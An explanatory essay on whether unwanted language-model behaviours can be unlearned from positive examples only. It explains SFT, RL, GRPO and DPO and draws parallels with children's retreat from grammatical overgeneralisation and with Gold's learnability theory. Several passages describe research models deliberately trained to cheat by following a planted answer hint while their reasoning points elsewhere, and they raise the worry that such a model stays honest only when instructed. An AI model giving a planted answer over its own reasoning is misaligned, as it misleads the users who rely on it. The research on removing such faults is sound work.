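# Can unwanted model behaviors be unlearned from positive examples alone?

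## What counts as learning from positive examples alone?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of how it should respond, but the resulting model often has behaviors that nobody wanted. It may flatter its users, invent references, or copy an answer that someone planted in the question. To remove such a fault, developers train the model again. They can show it good answers, and they can also tell it which of its own answers are bad.

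The standard account is that models benefit from negative signals, which show them which responses to avoid. Lambert (2025) lists this among the advantages of human feedback in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train assistants. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, calls negative signals very powerful because the model can learn from its mistakes. But they may not be necessary. Children say things like "she laughed me", and they stop making these errors even though adults rarely correct them.

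*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) sets out the terms linguists use to classify the evidence a learner receives. Positive evidence signals which forms are grammatical, and negative evidence signals which are not. Either can be direct, like a parent's explicit correction, or indirect, when the learner has to infer what is grammatical from context or from which forms occur together. These distinctions also apply to language models once it is clear what a model is and what training does to it.

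### Answers as probabilities

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. It does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities, so the formulas below use logarithms. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt sum to one, so training that makes one answer more likely must make some others less likely, though not necessarily the bad ones.

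In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to cheat on multiple-choice questions so they could test ways of removing the fault. (Researchers call a model with a deliberately implanted fault a model organism.) One of their prompts, which will serve as an example throughout, opens with a note that a senior researcher at MIT has named option E as correct. The question is how to rid social psychology experiments of evaluation apprehension, the subjects' worry that someone is judging them. The right answer is D, field experiments and unobtrusive methods. The cheating model reasons its way toward D, mentions the hint, and answers E.

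Suppose, with invented numbers, that this model ends on E 70% of the time, on D 20%, and on some other option 10%. We count all texts that end on the same letter as one answer.

### Three ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt and a target answer $y^+$ and adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far it is from producing the target:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y^+ \mid x).$$

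With D as the target, the loss starts at 1.61. If training lifts D to 80%, the loss drops to 0.22 whether the remaining 20% is all on E or all on the other options, because E does not appear in the formula. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as imitation of an expert, and an imitator is not told what the expert would never do.

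Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no target answer. The model produces its own answers, a judge scores each one, and training raises the expected score, or reward $r(x,y)$. The judge may be a program that checks the final answer, or a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers often subtract a penalty, with a weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the model as it was at the start, which they call the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the expected reward splits in two, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, point out:

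$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y \mid x).$$

Raising the first sum resembles SFT, except that the current model generates the answers (they are "on-policy"). SFT does not directly lower the second sum.

He and colleagues used a common variant called GRPO, which scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt. They drew four answers per prompt. If one answer is D and three are E, D gets a reward of +1 and each E gets −1. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of about +1.73 for D and −0.58 for each E. Training then makes D more likely and E less likely. If all four answers are the same, every score is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

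Preference training uses pairs of answers with one marked better. Its best-known form is direct preference optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. With $y^+$ the better answer and $y^-$ the worse, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

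where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: take the factor by which each answer's probability has changed since the start, and reduce the loss by making the good answer's factor larger than the bad answer's.

The formula is a rewritten form of RL. The model that maximizes reward minus drift gives each answer its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a constant. An answer's reward therefore equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of its change factor, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. In a standard model of human choice, the odds that a judge prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. The shared term cancels, so Rafailov and colleagues could drop the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly.

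### Four ways to convey that an answer is bad

Information about what to avoid can reach a model by four routes. For the MIT prompt, the training data would look like this:

| Kind of information | What the data hold for this prompt |
|---|---|
| Explicit penalty | The answer ending in E, marked for a decrease in probability |
| Comparison | The D answer and the E answer as a pair, with D marked better |
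| Labeled text | A text that contains the E answer, or the start of it, and states that it is wrong |
| Absence | The D answer only |

The simplest penalty reverses the sign of the SFT loss and minimizes $\log \pi(y^- \mid x)$. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that this loss has no floor, so training can keep lowering the bad answer's probability indefinitely, and that it doesn't specify a replacement answer. A gentler version, the unlikelihood loss $-\log(1 - \pi)$, appears in *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) for single tokens. Applied to E as if it were one token, this loss is 1.20 at a probability of 70% and nearly zero at 1%, so the pressure fades once the bad answer is rare. It also doesn't specify which answers should gain the lost probability. A reward of −1 is also an explicit penalty, though GRPO adds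 some comparison because an answer's score depends on the other answers in its group.

A preference comparison includes a good answer as well as a bad one. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses one kind of prompt to compare SFT on the good answer, an unlikelihood penalty on the bad answer, and DPO on both.

Labeled text is the unusual case because it is trained on with the ordinary SFT loss. He et al. tested one such method, Prefix-SFT. They cut off a cheating response partway through, appended a corrective sentence followed by sound reasoning and the right answer, and computed the loss only on the appended part. A loss on the whole text would also have made the cheating opening more likely. Other labeled texts could state that following the hint is a mistake. The model would then have to apply that statement when it answers, which a penalty does not require.

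The remaining kind of negative evidence is absence, which is what plain SFT provides. He and colleagues fine-tuned the cheating models on 1,000 questions with planted hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the true answer. Nothing in those data marks E as wrong, but a learner could still infer that it is, because the hinted option could have appeared as the answer to any of the 1,000 questions and never did. Linguists call this indirect negative evidence, and two of their hypotheses, entrenchment and preemption, describe how children might draw such a conclusion.

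However, the absence of a behavior is informative only in examples where the behavior could have occurred. A thousand good answers to questions *without* hints would contain no cheating either, but they would provide very little information about it. Developers cannot always construct suitable examples. The second fault that He and colleagues studied came from training on insecure code and appeared as harmful replies to many kinds of open-ended prompts. They had no specific trigger to target, so they had to use general safety data instead.

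### When the judge stays outside the loss

Suppose a judge, either a person or a program, samples ten answers to the MIT prompt from the cheating model and keeps only one, which says D. SFT on that answer uses the loss given above. No term in the loss lowers the probability of E, and no E answer appears in the data. But the data still depend on the judge's decision to reject the other nine answers.

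Developers routinely do this and call it rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) illustrates how much judgment can be invisible in the resulting training data. For a set of 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty, Chaudhry drew 19,200 answers from a small model, kept those that a checking program marked correct, and removed duplicates. That left 7,961 answers for fine-tuning, of which only 595 came from the hard problems. GRPO used the same checking program and the same number of answers, but trained on both right and wrong ones.

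There is a precise sense in which the discarded answers still count. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SFT on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the RL objective. The reasoning is short. Let the reward be 1 for an answer the judge keeps and 0 for one the judge discards, and let $q$ be the model that produced the samples. Since $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$,

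$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, r\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[r \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The last expectation is the negative of the SFT loss on the kept answers. Reducing that loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward, even though the sum includes none of the discarded answers.

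The filter discards the information in the failed examples. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), leaving out negative examples keeps training stable, but on difficult problems there may be few positive ones, and training encourages the model to stay close to whatever produced the data.

Negative judgments are also hidden in positive examples that weren't produced by rejection sampling. According to BlueDot Impact, OpenAI took the human-written demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early assistant, from 40 labelers who had passed a screening test. Much of the SFT data for Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert describes, came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, models whose own training had included preference feedback. If no negative judgment may enter at any point, hardly any modern fine-tuning dataset qualifies.

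So "positive examples alone" needs two senses. In the strict sense, nobody's judgment that an answer is bad has shaped the data. This sense applies to children, to the theory of what is learnable in principle, and roughly to models that learn from ordinary text, though developers filter web pages too. In the looser sense, the learner sees only good answers and the loss only raises their probability, even if a judge removed bad ones beforehand. From here on, the term has the looser sense for fine-tuning, with the word "filtered" added wherever a judge selected the answers. Labeled text doesn't qualify in either sense, because the learner sees the bad answers.

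### Rarer, or only less preferred?

Training can make a bad answer less probable in absolute terms or less probable relative to the good answer, and either can easily happen without the other.

Suppose DPO moves the cheating model from 20% for D and 70% for E to 10% for D and 5% for E. D used to be less than a third as probable as E and is now twice as probable, so with $\beta$ set to 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. Yet the probability of D, the right answer, has halved, and the model now picks some other wrong option 85% of the time. The loss doesn't penalize this because it depends only on the gap between D and E.

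In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the good answer's probability likelihood displacement. They produced it even when training small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

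The mismatch can also occur in the other direction. Suppose a model gives a good answer to a prompt 10% of the time and a harmful one 2% of the time, and training raises these rates to 60% and 6%. The good answer was five times as probable as the harmful one and is now ten times as probable. Both the SFT loss and the DPO loss have improved, but users see the harmful answer three times as often as before. Someone who wants a behavior gone needs to know its absolute rate, which a report that a model "prefers" good answers does not provide.

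### Suppressed or erased?

A model may still be capable of giving a bad answer even when the probability of that answer is close to zero. Suppression means that the model no longer shows a behavior under ordinary conditions, while erasure means that it has lost the capacity for it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, places these at the two ends of a scale, with weakened but partly recoverable knowledge in between. It puts most gradient-based methods at the suppression end, where unusual prompts can sometimes bring the material back. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) similarly found that most of the approximate unlearning methods it examined left the information recoverable from the models' intermediate layers, including in cases where the outputs suggested success.

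For most unwanted behaviors, developers want lasting suppression rather than erasure. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them. Similarly, a model that had lost the concept of following a planted hint could not warn anyone about planted hints.

He and colleagues therefore test whether the correction lasts separately from whether it works at first. They measure how often the fault appears right after the corrective training, then measure it again after training the model further, either on the data that originally caused the fault or on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples. If the fault returns after the harmless examples, the result is more informative, because nothing in them teaches cheating. A return after the original data is harder to interpret, because a model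 that had never cheated would also learn to cheat from that data. How quickly the fault returns therefore means little without such a model for comparison.

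## How do children stop making errors that nobody corrects?

English speakers say "give the library the books", but they don't say "donate the library the books". They say "donate the books to the library" instead. A child who has picked up the pattern from "give", "send" and "show" could easily extend it to "donate", and nobody tells the child not to. Linguists call this problem Baker's paradox, after a 1979 paper by C. L. Baker. The child can't rule out "donate the library the books" just because they have never heard it, since they have never heard most of the good sentences of English either. Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, in *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, illustrate the puzzle with "he fell the ball", which is ungrammatical, and "I dropped the ball", which is fine even if the child has only heard "the ball dropped".

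The paradox depends on three assumptions: children extend patterns to new words, adults don't tell them when they have gone too far, and the exceptions are arbitrary, so no deeper rule would predict them. There is little doubt about the first. Children say "she laughed me" and "Mom, I fell the ball", which they are unlikely to have copied from anyone. Extending a pattern to a case where it does not hold is called overgeneralization. Linguists still argue about how much adults correct children and how arbitrary the exceptions are.

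### How much do adults correct?

Brown and Hanlon (1970) examined recorded conversations between parents and young children and found that parents' approval depended on whether what the child said was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. Boyd and Goldberg (2011) point out in *Learning What NOT to Say* that a child who says "Me loves you, Mommy" will probably get a hug. They also mention a famous exception, a caregiver who corrected "Nobody don't love me" eight times without responding to what the child was saying.

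Parents often repeat a child's meaning in the correct form. After "mouses", a parent may say "yes, those are mice". Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied these reformulations in recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated errors significantly more often than they repeated correct utterances, and at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word form, vocabulary and syntax. For some children, adults reformulated up to two-thirds of the errors. The children seemed to notice, since they sometimes repeated the corrected words, and they objected when the adult had misunderstood them.

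Boyd and Goldberg doubt that most children get this much help. Four of the five parents had a college education, and adults who know they are being recorded may speak more carefully than usual. Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky (2022), in *Of mouses and mans*, found a lower rate in a much larger sample. They searched transcripts of 223 children for irregular plurals such as "mice" and "feet". The children got 8% of them wrong, and adults reformulated 27.3% of those errors. After a reformulation, the children were twice as likely to repeat the error as to adopt the correct form.

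Marcus (1993) argued in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* that children are unlikely to need parents' feedback on their grammar. This feedback is noisy. A given reaction may follow good sentences somewhat more often than bad ones, so a single reaction is weak evidence. Marcus calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical. No kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. Some of the apparent feedback may also be an artifact. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so if a parent repeats a child's exact words, those words were probably grammatical, whether or not the parent was reacting to the grammar.

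The data on plurals support part of this. Adults echoed 34.1% of the correct forms and 16.1% of the wrong ones, but a child can learn very little from that difference when 92% of the forms are already correct. Reformulations are better evidence than Marcus's figure suggests, at least for this kind of error. Adults in the sample never reformulated a correct plural, so a child who noticed even one reformulation could be fairly sure of having made a mistake. But adults did not reformulate nearly three-quarters of the errors, and children everywhere still learn correct plurals such as "mice".

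A reformulation is also an odd sort of negative example. "Yes, those are mice" is a grammatical sentence that does not mention "mouses", so the child has to compare it with what they just said to find the correction.

### Stopping an error that has already begun

Children say "goed" for a while and then stop, which Marcus calls the "unlearning" of errors. This retreat is the closest human counterpart to a model that has picked up a fault, because the child already produces the bad form and has to produce it less. It therefore matters more for the question of unlearning than Baker's paradox, which is about how speakers know that a sentence is wrong.

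Waller and colleagues tried to reduce plural errors such as "snowmans" in three- and four-year-olds, who played a counting game with an experimenter over video. At the start, the children got 65% of the irregular plurals wrong. One group heard the experimenter use the correct form ("I remember a snake and some snowmen") and then said the plural themselves, without feedback. The other group spoke first and heard the correct form afterwards, so a child who said "snowmans" heard it reformulated as "snowmen". Both groups heard each correct form equally often.

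Errors fell in the group that heard the correct forms first, and were still lower in a test at the end. They did not fall reliably in the group that got reformulations. But the difference in improvement between the groups was not statistically significant, so this experiment does not establish that reformulations are worse. In a second experiment, with a simpler game, every child learned some words each way. Errors fell for both sets of words, and reformulations again did no better than hearing the correct forms first.

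Saxton (1997) had found the opposite, with children learning much more from reformulations. But Saxton taught invented irregular forms such as "pell" and "pold" to children who knew they were supposed to be learning new words. Waller and colleagues used familiar words in a game about something else, which is closer to how children usually hear reformulations. They also suspect that children practice an error each time they make it, and that feedback at best offsets the harm of saying "snowmans" again.

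Children who were already making an error made it less often after hearing and repeating correct forms, though nobody pointed out their mistakes. The final test came at the end of the same session, so we don't know whether the improvement lasted.

### Two ways to learn from an absence

"Mice" directly replaces "mouses", but it is less obvious what replaces "she laughed me". A child might infer that "she laughed me" goes with "I laughed" because "he rolled the ball" goes with "the ball rolled". There are two main hypotheses about how ordinary speech could undo this inference.

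According to the entrenchment hypothesis, each time a child hears "laugh" in a sentence like "the baby laughed", "stop laughing" or "she made me laugh", the child gains a little evidence against uses that never occur, such as "she laughed me". After ten sentences with "laugh", the absence of "she laughed me" could easily be chance, but after a thousand it looks like a fact about the verb. Children should therefore be less likely to use frequent verbs in new ways than rare verbs.

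According to the preemption hypothesis, a child learns not to say "she laughed me" only from occasions when someone could have said it but said something else. For example, somebody tickles the child, the child laughs, and an adult describes what happened. The child expects "she laughed you" but hears "she made you laugh". If this happens once, the adult might have made a slip or meant something subtly different. If it happens every time, the child learns that "made you laugh" is how people express this meaning. The hypothesis explains how children learn to say "went" instead of "goed" in the same way.

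A definition that appears in *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* (2020) makes the role of context explicit. The strength of preemption for "laugh" is the probability

$$P(\text{“make X laugh”} \mid \text{a context that suits “laugh X” at least as well, and the verb “laugh”}).$$

Sentences like "the baby laughed" do not enter into it, because no one is causing the laughter.

Every "made me laugh" is also a use of "laugh", so all preemptive evidence is also entrenching evidence. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) counts both kinds in about five million utterances from conversations between children and caregivers, for use in experiments on language models. "Laugh" occurs 1,781 times as a verb, and all of these uses count toward entrenchment, but only the 99 of the "make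 X laugh" type count toward preemption. "Cry" occurs 6,166 times, more than three times as often, but has only 49 preemptive uses. Going by raw counts, entrenchment should make "she cried me" sound worse than "she laughed me", and preemption should do the reverse.

Under both hypotheses, the child learns from good sentences alone. The hypotheses differ on which of those sentences are evidence against the bad one.

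### Frequent verbs resist new uses

The main evidence for entrenchment is that people object more to a wrong use of a common verb than to the same use of a rare one. *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption* (Robenalt and Goldberg, 2015) reviews the studies that found this. Brooks and colleagues (1999) showed children aged three to eight actions that they could describe with either a common or a rare verb, such as "disappear" and "vanish", and then prompted them to use the verbs transitively. At every age, children did this more readily with the rare verbs. Theakston (2004) asked five-year-olds, eight-year-olds and adults to judge twelve pairs of sentences, and they tended to prefer "I dripped the carpet with juice" to "I spilled the carpet with juice".

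Ambridge, Pine, Rowland and Young (2008) tested three pairs of verbs, each with a common verb and a rarer one: "fall" and "tumble", "disappear" and "vanish", "laugh" and "giggle". They also taught participants invented verbs with the same meanings. In the wrong construction, the rarer verb of each pair sounded better than the common one, and the invented verbs sounded better still, even though common words usually make a sentence sound more natural.

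Stefanowitsch (2008) proposed a way to calculate how surprising an absence is. In the corpus that Stefanowitsch used, 1,824 of 136,551 verbs were in the "give someone something" pattern, and "say" occurred 3,333 times. If "say" were as likely as any other verb to appear in the pattern, the expected number of cases would be

$$\frac{1{,}824 \times 3{,}333}{136{,}551} \approx 44.5.$$

The actual number was zero, so a learner could conclude that "Dad said Sue something nice" is wrong.

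Boyd and Goldberg object that this would rule out too much. "Cough", "swim" and "snore" are common verbs that people almost never use with an object, and yet "the python coughed her back out" and "snoring his head off" are fine. People don't assume that every use they haven't heard of a common verb is wrong. The calculation also doesn't help with rare verbs in rare constructions, where the expected number is close to zero.

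Boyd and Goldberg explain the frequency effect differently. A common verb usually has a common alternative. In a large corpus of American English, for example, "make something disappear" appears ten times as often as "make something vanish". Children who resist "disappear it" more than "vanish it" may therefore be responding to how often they hear the alternative rather than to the verb's overall frequency.

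### What happens when people hear the alternative

Brooks and Tomasello (1999) tested preemption with invented verbs, which the children had never heard before. All the children heard a verb used without an object, as in "the cow is chamming", and some also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham". An experimenter then asked what someone had done to the cow. Six- and seven-year-olds who had heard the "making" version were less than half as likely as the others to answer "chammed the cow".

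Boyd and Goldberg ran three experiments on adjectives like "asleep", "afraid" and "alive", which English speakers don't normally put before a noun. People say "the sleepy boy", but not "the asleep boy". In each experiment, about twenty adults watched one of two labeled animals move across a screen and said which one had moved. They could say "the asleep cow" or "the cow that's asleep". Some of the labels were similar invented words, such as "ablim" and "adax". The experiments differed only in what the participants heard the experimenter say beforehand.

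| Examples heard beforehand | Invented a-words placed before the noun | Real a-words placed before the noun |
|---|---|---|
| No a-words | 62% | 20% |
| "The pig that was ablim" | 24% | 14% |
| "The hamster that's ablim and proud of himself" | 89% | 31% |

In the second experiment, participants heard two of the four invented words, three times each, and never heard anyone reject "the ablim pig". Placement before the noun fell from 62% to 24%. It also fell for the other two invented words, so participants had applied the restriction to the whole category. Boyd and Goldberg point out that adults already have such a category, and that a child still forming it would presumably need more examples.

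The third experiment is the most informative about teaching by omission. The participants heard the invented words just as often, and again only after the noun. But "proud of himself" can't go before a noun in English ("the proud of himself hamster"), so the whole phrase had to follow the noun, whatever kind of word "ablim" was. The participants discounted the absence of examples before the noun, and used the invented words there 89% of the time. Boyd and Goldberg suggest that this exceeds the original 62% because the participants ignored the uninformative examples and followed the remaining ones, which had invented adjectives of other shapes before the noun. Entrenchment can't easily explain the contrast, because the two experiments contained equal numbers of examples.

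Very young children can reason in a similar way. Gergely and colleagues (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult who turned on a light with her head. A week later, most of them copied her. But when she had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands, most of them used their own hands instead.

The cheating models described earlier could present a similar problem, because the good answers they are trained on may include another reason for the fault to be absent. If every honest answer in the training data came after an instruction to ignore hints, a model that generalized as these participants did could learn to be honest only when given that instruction, and keep cheating without it.

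Robenalt and Goldberg tested the two hypotheses by asking when a verb's frequency matters. They first had people rephrase strange sentences. For "the magician disappeared the rabbit", 18 out of 20 gave the same alternative, "the magician made the rabbit disappear". People did not agree in this way on "the lifeguard swam the children to shore". If entrenchment is right, a common verb should make both kinds of sentence sound worse than a rare verb does, but if preemption is right, frequency should matter only where there is an established alternative.

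In the first experiment, 108 people rated sentences with 14 pairs of verbs on a five-point scale. The common verbs were on average about 16 times as frequent as the rare ones. The rare verb had an advantage of 0.45 points when an alternative existed, but the difference was 0.003 points when none did. When the analysis left out ordinary sentences with the same verbs, the advantage shrank to 0.28 points and just missed statistical significance. A second experiment, with 20 pairs of verbs all in one construction, showed the same pattern.

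The way the sentences were sorted is a weakness. People who find a sentence acceptable tend not to rephrase it, so acceptable sentences were more likely to end up in the group without an alternative. This could explain why that group got better ratings overall, as Robenalt and Goldberg acknowledge, but not why frequency mattered in only one of the groups.

### When the frequencies rise and fall together

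Studies that used real verbs and their frequencies in large collections of text have contradicted each other. In two 2012 papers, Ambridge and colleagues found that preemption explained nothing beyond what entrenchment explained. In 2014, with a larger collection, they found the reverse. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (2015), ratings from people aged 5–6, 9–10 and 18–22 supported entrenchment in the two older groups and did not support preemption.

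We would expect this if the two measures are nearly the same. Verbs that are common overall tend to be common in the competing construction as well. When two predictors are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, a regression can attribute the effect to either one, and a change of corpus may be enough to change which. Researchers also don't know what any particular participant has heard, so they have to estimate it from other people's speech and writing.

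Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, reanalyzed the conflicting data with better measures. For sentences like "she poured the cup with water", they almost always found an effect when they tested preemption or entrenchment alone, but could rarely separate their effects. Errors such as "unsqueeze" made this easier, because the entrenching evidence is the verb "squeeze" and the preempting evidence is a different word with the right meaning, such as "release", so how often each occurs can vary independently. Both effects appeared for these errors and were reliable across the studies as a whole, and preemption seemed to grow stronger with age.

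Ambridge and colleagues suspect that neither is a separate mechanism, and that both effects arise as learners work out how to express a meaning. The computational model in *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* shows how that could happen. Early in training, all of a verb's uses compete. Once the model has learned which constructions can express causation, most of the competition is between those constructions, and the effect of the verb's other uses shrinks.

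Invented languages avoid the problem of collinear frequencies because the experimenter decides what everyone hears. Samara and colleagues taught 80 adults a language in which one of two particles, "gos" or "kem", follows each verb. Over 192 training trials, the participants heard the verb "chila" ("bounce") 64 times with "gos" and never with "kem". Another verb, "coomo", occurred equally often with both particles.

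Everyone heard the same words equally often, and only the meanings differed. In the preemption group, both particles meant that someone was acting on an object, so anyone who said "chila gos" could have said "chila kem" instead. In the entrenchment group, "gos" had that meaning and "kem" meant that the object moved by itself, so the two did not compete. Participants then rated "chila kem" and "panjol kem", whose verb they had not heard in training. Both combinations were new, so a lower rating for "chila kem" would mean that participants had learned from its absence.

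The preemption group did rate it lower, and the entrenchment group did not. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, was 138.92 for preemption and 0.09 for entrenchment. The second number is evidence of no effect, not just a failure to find one. The preemption effect was modest. *General notes on update*, a plan by the same team for a study with children, reports it as 0.65 points in an earlier study with adults, compared with a difference of 2.55 points between combinations people had heard and ones they had not.

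The team's full series, published in 2025, had five experiments of this kind, some with verbs and some with nouns. In all five, participants in the preemption condition rated the missing combinations lower for familiar words than for new ones. None showed such an effect for entrenchment, and three gave evidence that there was none.

This shows that people can learn a restriction from good examples alone, and that an expression's absence is far more informative when a competing expression has the same meaning. Whether entrenchment plays any part in natural languages is still an open question. A session of an hour or less is a poor test of a process that is supposed to build up over thousands of sentences and several years, and the results for "unsqueeze" still need an explanation. Learning to avoid "chila kem" also differs from retreat, because the participants had never been in the habit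 of saying it.

### Are the exceptions arbitrary?

Children would not need to learn from absences if they could infer how "donate" and "laugh" behave from other properties of the words. Steven Pinker argued in 1989 that they could infer much of this from meaning, because verbs fall into narrow classes by meaning and a construction accepts some classes and excludes others. "Roll" and "bounce" describe movements that a person can directly cause in a ball. "Laugh" and "giggle" describe something that the laugher does, even if somebody else provoked it, so "she laughed me" doesn't fit. The sound of a word can matter too. The "give someone something" pattern tends to exclude Latin-sounding verbs, so children could rule out "donate" on that basis.

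There is good evidence that a verb's meaning affects how strongly people object to errors with it. Ambridge, Pine, Rowland and Young (2008) used three pairs of verbs from three of Pinker's classes. Participants objected most to errors with verbs of laughing, which describe the actions an outsider can least directly control. They showed the same pattern with invented verbs, which had a meaning but no history of use.

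But meaning doesn't explain every exception. A magician can banish a woman but can't "vanish" her, and "guarantee" sounds as Latin as "explain", yet people can guarantee someone a job and can't "explain someone a problem". Boyd and Goldberg conclude that a word has to fit a construction's meaning to be acceptable, but that fitting is not enough. A child would also still have to learn which class each verb belongs to.

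Charles Yang's alternative does without fine distinctions of meaning and counts words. Under Yang's Tolerance Principle, a rule that could apply to $N$ words survives as long as its exceptions number no more than

$$\frac{N}{\ln N}.$$

Yang derives the limit on exceptions from processing time. He assumes that a speaker goes through a list of exceptions, the most frequent first, before applying the rule, so each additional exception delays all the regular words. If the list gets too long, it is faster on average to drop the rule and store every word separately. When a few words are very common and most are rare, as is typically the case in language, the break-even point for $N$ words is roughly $N/\ln N$ exceptions, or about 21 for 100 verbs.

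This gives a second explanation of retreat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child knows 100 verbs that might allow the "give someone something" pattern and has heard 85 of them used that way. The other 15 are within the limit of 21, so the child adopts the rule and says "donate the library the books". Later the child knows 200 such verbs and has not heard 60 of them in the pattern, which exceeds the new limit of 37. The child then drops the general rule and keeps the pattern only for verbs heard in it, or for smaller groups of verbs where a narrower rule still holds. Hearing correct sentences and learning more verbs are enough to end the error. The child still uses absence as evidence, but only by counting how many verbs have not occurred in the pattern, and never has to ask why nobody says "donate the library the books" in particular.

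Yang (2015) also disputes Boyd and Goldberg's explanation of "asleep", arguing from recorded speech to children that the absence of "the asleep cat" is too weak a clue. A child could instead notice what such words have in common with "here", "out" and prepositional phrases. People say "wide awake" much as they say "right here", and they don't put phrases like "on drugs" before a noun. "Asleep" itself descends from the Old English for "on sleep". A child who groups these words together from the grammatical sentences they hear needs no further evidence to learn that "asleep" doesn't go before a noun.

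That may well be how children learn about "asleep", but it fits the results for "ablim" less well. "The pig that was ablim" does not show that "ablim" belongs with "asleep", since "the pig that was sleepy" is equally grammatical. The participants' evidence was that the experimenter could have said "the ablim pig" and didn't, and the effect disappeared when they had another explanation for that choice.

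## When can a learner infer a prohibition from what it never sees?

The adults who heard "the pig that was ablim" and then avoided "the ablim pig" took a risk, because no sentence they heard ruled the phrase out. The experimenter could have used it a minute later. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied when a learner can safely infer that something it hasn't seen is prohibited. This depends mostly on what the learner can assume about the source of the examples.

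### A game with no end

In 1967, E. Mark Gold described language learning as a game. A language is any set of strings, such as the set of all grammatical English sentences. The learner knows a list of candidate languages and must work out which one is the target. An adversary reveals an endless sequence of examples, and the learner names a candidate after each one. The learner identifies the target "in the limit" if, from some point on, every guess is right. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right, and the learner need not know when it has succeeded.

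Gold compared two kinds of data, texts and informants. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text as data that contains every string of the target at least once, in any order, and no other strings. An informant labels every possible string as inside or outside the target. A text therefore has only positive examples, while an informant also includes all the negative ones. A class of languages is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, whatever order the adversary chooses for the data.

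Some very simple classes are not identifiable from text. Let the strings be the positive whole numbers, and let the candidates be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers. Suppose some learner could identify every one of these. The adversary could then set a trap:

1. Show the number 1 over and over. This is a complete text for {1}, so the learner must at some point guess {1}.
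2. Then show 2 over and over. The whole sequence is now a complete text for {1, 2}, so the learner must at some point guess {1, 2}.
3. Go on to 3, 4 and every later number in the same way, waiting each time for the matching guess.

Every number eventually appears, so the adversary has produced a text for the set of all whole numbers. But the learner keeps switching from one finite set to the next and never settles on the right answer. A cautious learner, who always guesses the smallest set that fits, gets every finite set right but fails on the infinite one. A bold learner, who guesses "all whole numbers" from the start, gets the infinite set right but can't discover its mistake if the target is {1, …, 7}, because every example also fits its guess.

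A child who says "she laughed me" is like the bold learner. The child's version of English includes all the correct sentences and some incorrect ones, so no correct sentence contradicts it.

Labeled negatives remove the obstacle. The learner can guess "all whole numbers" until it sees a number labeled "outside", and from then on guess all the numbers below the smallest one with that label. If the target is {1, …, 7}, the guess is correct once the learner sees the label on 8. The first guess stays correct if the target is the full set, because no number is ever labeled "outside".

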